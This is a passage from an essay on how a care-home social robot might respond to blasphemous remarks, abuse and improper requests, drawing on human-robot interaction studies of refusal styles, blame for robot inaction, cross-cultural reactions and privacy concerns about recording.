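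Recording a suspected violation can be as dangerous as reporting it. The robot's log might contain the man's name, the time, his words and a confidence score, and a relative, a hacker or a prosecutor could later treat it as neutral evidence. In a quarrel like the one that led to Asia Bibi's trial, such a log would give one side evidence that seemed impartial. The risk exists even in England, because residents and staff may have family in countries where blasphemy is a crime, and recordings can reach those countries.

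It is therefore safest if the robot doesn't store such judgements about named people. If it needs to learn something from the afternoon, it can store "keep the lounge quiet at prayer times" without accusing anyone. Threats are different, because a carer has to know if the man says he will hit Mrs Khan. The robot can report the threat without including his opinion of God.

### Matching the reply to the offence

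When the robot does have good reason to object, it has to decide how firmly. Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Tom Williams studied this choice in 2019. Fifty-eight Americans watched videos in which Pepper teaches two students the game Battleship. While one student is out of the room, the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper answers with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or with a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply and rated them on several scales.

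The rebuke was clearly too harsh for the student who wanted a hint, and this was the only combination that made the robot less likeable. The evidence that the question was too gentle for the request about the wallet was weaker. Participants found it too polite, but they didn't like the robot any less. Jackson concludes that if a robot has to err, it should be too gentle rather than too harsh.

The participants broadly agreed that looking in the wallet was worse than giving a hint. In the lounge, the man may think "God must be asleep" is as trivial as a hint, while Mrs Khan may think it is as serious as theft, so a reply that seems firm enough to her would seem much too harsh to him. A harsh reply may also be less likely to change his mind. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which forceful messages persuaded people who already thought an issue was important, while polite ones worked better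 on people who didn't.

People react to more than the wording of a refusal. Another of Jackson's experiments, with the smaller robot Nao, suggested that people may look more favourably on a refusal from a robot presented as male than from one presented as female.

### Direct, but polite

People soften criticism in several ways, and not all of them suit a robot. Terran Mott and her colleagues first compared four styles with 31 university students. In 2026 Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, repeated the comparison online with 200 people. Participants watched videos in which someone makes an improper request to a robot while a teammate is out of the room. He asks it to tamper with payment codes, help him cheat, join in bullying or play a prank. The robot objects in one of these styles:

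- bluntly, without softening
- formally, with apologies and references to the rules
- familiarly, with informal and sometimes passive-aggressive language, as one of the team
- by hinting, with generalities and understatement

Each person saw four of the sixteen combinations. The table gives their average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

| Style | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
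|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Familiar | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hinting | 4.05 | 5.14 |

People preferred the two direct styles and rated the formal one most appropriate. One participant complained that the robot's vaguer replies left it unclear whether it was saying yes or no. A human colleague who says "wow, you really asked that" can be understood because the listener knows the colleague's tone and history.

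Mott and colleagues found strong evidence against their expectation that particular styles would seem more proportionate to particular offences. They nevertheless recommend bluntness for breaches with material consequences and formality for social ones. Their data support being direct but give little support for switching between these two direct styles, because the ranking of styles by effectiveness didn't depend on the offence either. Of the 200 participants, 188 were North American, and hinting may be more acceptable where people routinely criticise each other that way.

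At the end, participants could say what else they would want to know about such a robot, and about 20 raised another worry, privacy or surveillance. Some wanted to know whether it would report people to a supervisor. A robot has to overhear and judge a remark before it can object, so even a perfectly worded objection shows everyone in the room that it is listening.

### Answering sexist abuse in three countries

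The participants in those studies were mostly American. In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse* (2022), Winkle, Jackson and colleagues compared 66 people at an American university with 82 in Sweden and 77 in Japan. All watched a female-looking robot encourage two young people to study robotics. The robot said that the future is "too important to be left to men", and the young man swore at it and told it that girls belong in the kitchen. The robot then either refused to engage ("I won't respond to that"), gave a reason ("That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots") or insulted him back.

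The robot that gave a reason was more credible than the one that refused to engage, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on the country or the viewer's gender. They also say in their discussion that giving a reason made the robot more credible than counterattacking did, but their results on that comparison were inconclusive.

Participants' choices differed by country when they picked the best of four general approaches. The most popular in all three countries was to show understanding for the young man's frustration without apologising, which about 71 per cent of the Americans, 61 per cent of the Swedes and 51 per cent of the Japanese chose. An apology came second in Japan, with about 26 per cent, but only about 5 per cent of the Americans and 6 per cent of the Swedes chose it, none of them women. Hitting back came second in Sweden and the United States and last in Japan.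 The four approaches didn't include giving a reason, the reply that had made the robot most credible.

A designer could conclude that a reasoned answer is a fair default in all three countries, but that its tone should vary. The evidence for Japan is weaker, because participants there watched Western actors with Japanese subtitles. The abuse was also unmistakable. To give a reasoned answer to "God must be asleep", the robot would need to know what the man was claiming, and it could not cite a fact to settle whether God sleeps, as it could about mixed teams.

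### Do people blame a robot for doing nothing?

Silence would be an easy default if people never blamed a robot for it. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) used a version of the trolley problem to study how people judge a robot's moral decisions. In their second experiment, a runaway train is about to kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot can stop it by opening a chute, but this will kill another miner. Participants said whether opening the chute was permissible, learned what the repairman or robot did, and rated how much blame the decision deserved.

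Among people who read about a robot, 25 per cent of the Americans and 19 per cent of the Japanese rejected the idea of judging it morally. The analysis covered the remaining 422 Americans and 712 Japanese. Among the Japanese, 51 per cent thought it was permissible for the robot to open the chute, but only 40 per cent thought it was permissible for the man. Americans made almost no distinction, at 55 per cent for the robot and 57 per cent for the man.

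The pattern of blame was more similar between the countries. On a scale from no blame to the most possible, the robot that did nothing received an average of 23.7 points, and the man who did nothing received 14.3. When they opened the chute, the robot received 42.4 and the man 41.2. The researchers found no sign that the extra blame for an inactive robot differed between the countries, although this extra blame was not statistically significant in the American sample alone.

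People may judge a robot's inaction more harshly than a person's. But participants blamed the robot considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, which is a reason for a robot to be cautious about stepping in. Letting miners die is also very different from letting a joke pass, and Komatsu and colleagues didn't ask how people feel about a robot that corrects them.

### Does a robot have any standing to correct people?

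Some researchers think that a robot should sometimes break a local norm on purpose. Winkle and colleagues point to a 2019 UNESCO report, which warned that female-sounding assistants that put up with abuse spread the idea that women should do the same. In a care home where residents habitually mock a carer's accent, a robot that follows the local norm will laugh along or keep quiet, and the carer may conclude that the mockery is considered acceptable there.

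In *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, Mott (2024) asked 40 people to imagine their first day as a designer of robot behaviour and judge a robot's replies to sexist remarks. They largely agreed that a good reply should help the speaker to reflect and improve. They also considered bystanders, and one man wrote that an apologetic robot tells the women on a team that the remark was acceptable.

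Zhu and colleagues draw on Confucian ethics, in which people's duties come from their roles and a good friend has a duty to object when you do wrong. They argue that a robot on a team has a similar duty to care about its teammates' character. The aim is for people to learn to criticise themselves, so that the robot no longer needs to blame them.

The objection is that blaming someone requires standing, which a manager, a friend or a fellow believer may have and a stranger may lack. Mott's participants disagreed about this even when only people were involved. Some thought everyone on a team shares the duty to speak up, and others thought it belongs to leaders. One man thought all his colleagues should point out problems, but doubted that anyone would buy a robot to challenge their beliefs. In the 2026 study, 17 of the 200 participants worried that a robot might enforce its designers' norms,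 and about 15 asked about its creators' values and biases.

This objection seems right about moral rebukes. A friend who criticises the resident risks the friendship and has to listen to criticism in return. The robot risks nothing, and its standards come partly from a company she has never dealt with. She may also be unable to leave the home where it works.

But a robot could do much that is useful without having authority over anyone. It can decline to repeat the joke to Mrs Khan, because that is a decision about its own conduct. It can tell the man that she is praying, which he may not have noticed. In a community that expects its members to denounce blasphemers, it can break the local norm by not denouncing them, and this is the clearest case in which it should break one.

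Abuse of someone in the room is harder. If a resident insults a carer's race when only the robot is there to hear it, she has a claim to some support, and she gets none if the robot says nothing. If residents have agreed to a rule against abusing staff, the home could authorise the robot to remind him of it, briefly and formally, on the home's behalf. The home can't authorise the robot to decide what counts as an insult to God, because the home has no authority over that itself, though residents of any faith or none could agree not to disturb people at prayer.

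So when the man says that God must be asleep, the robot has little reason to mention God. If Mrs Khan looks upset, it can tell a carer that she might like company, without reporting who said what.
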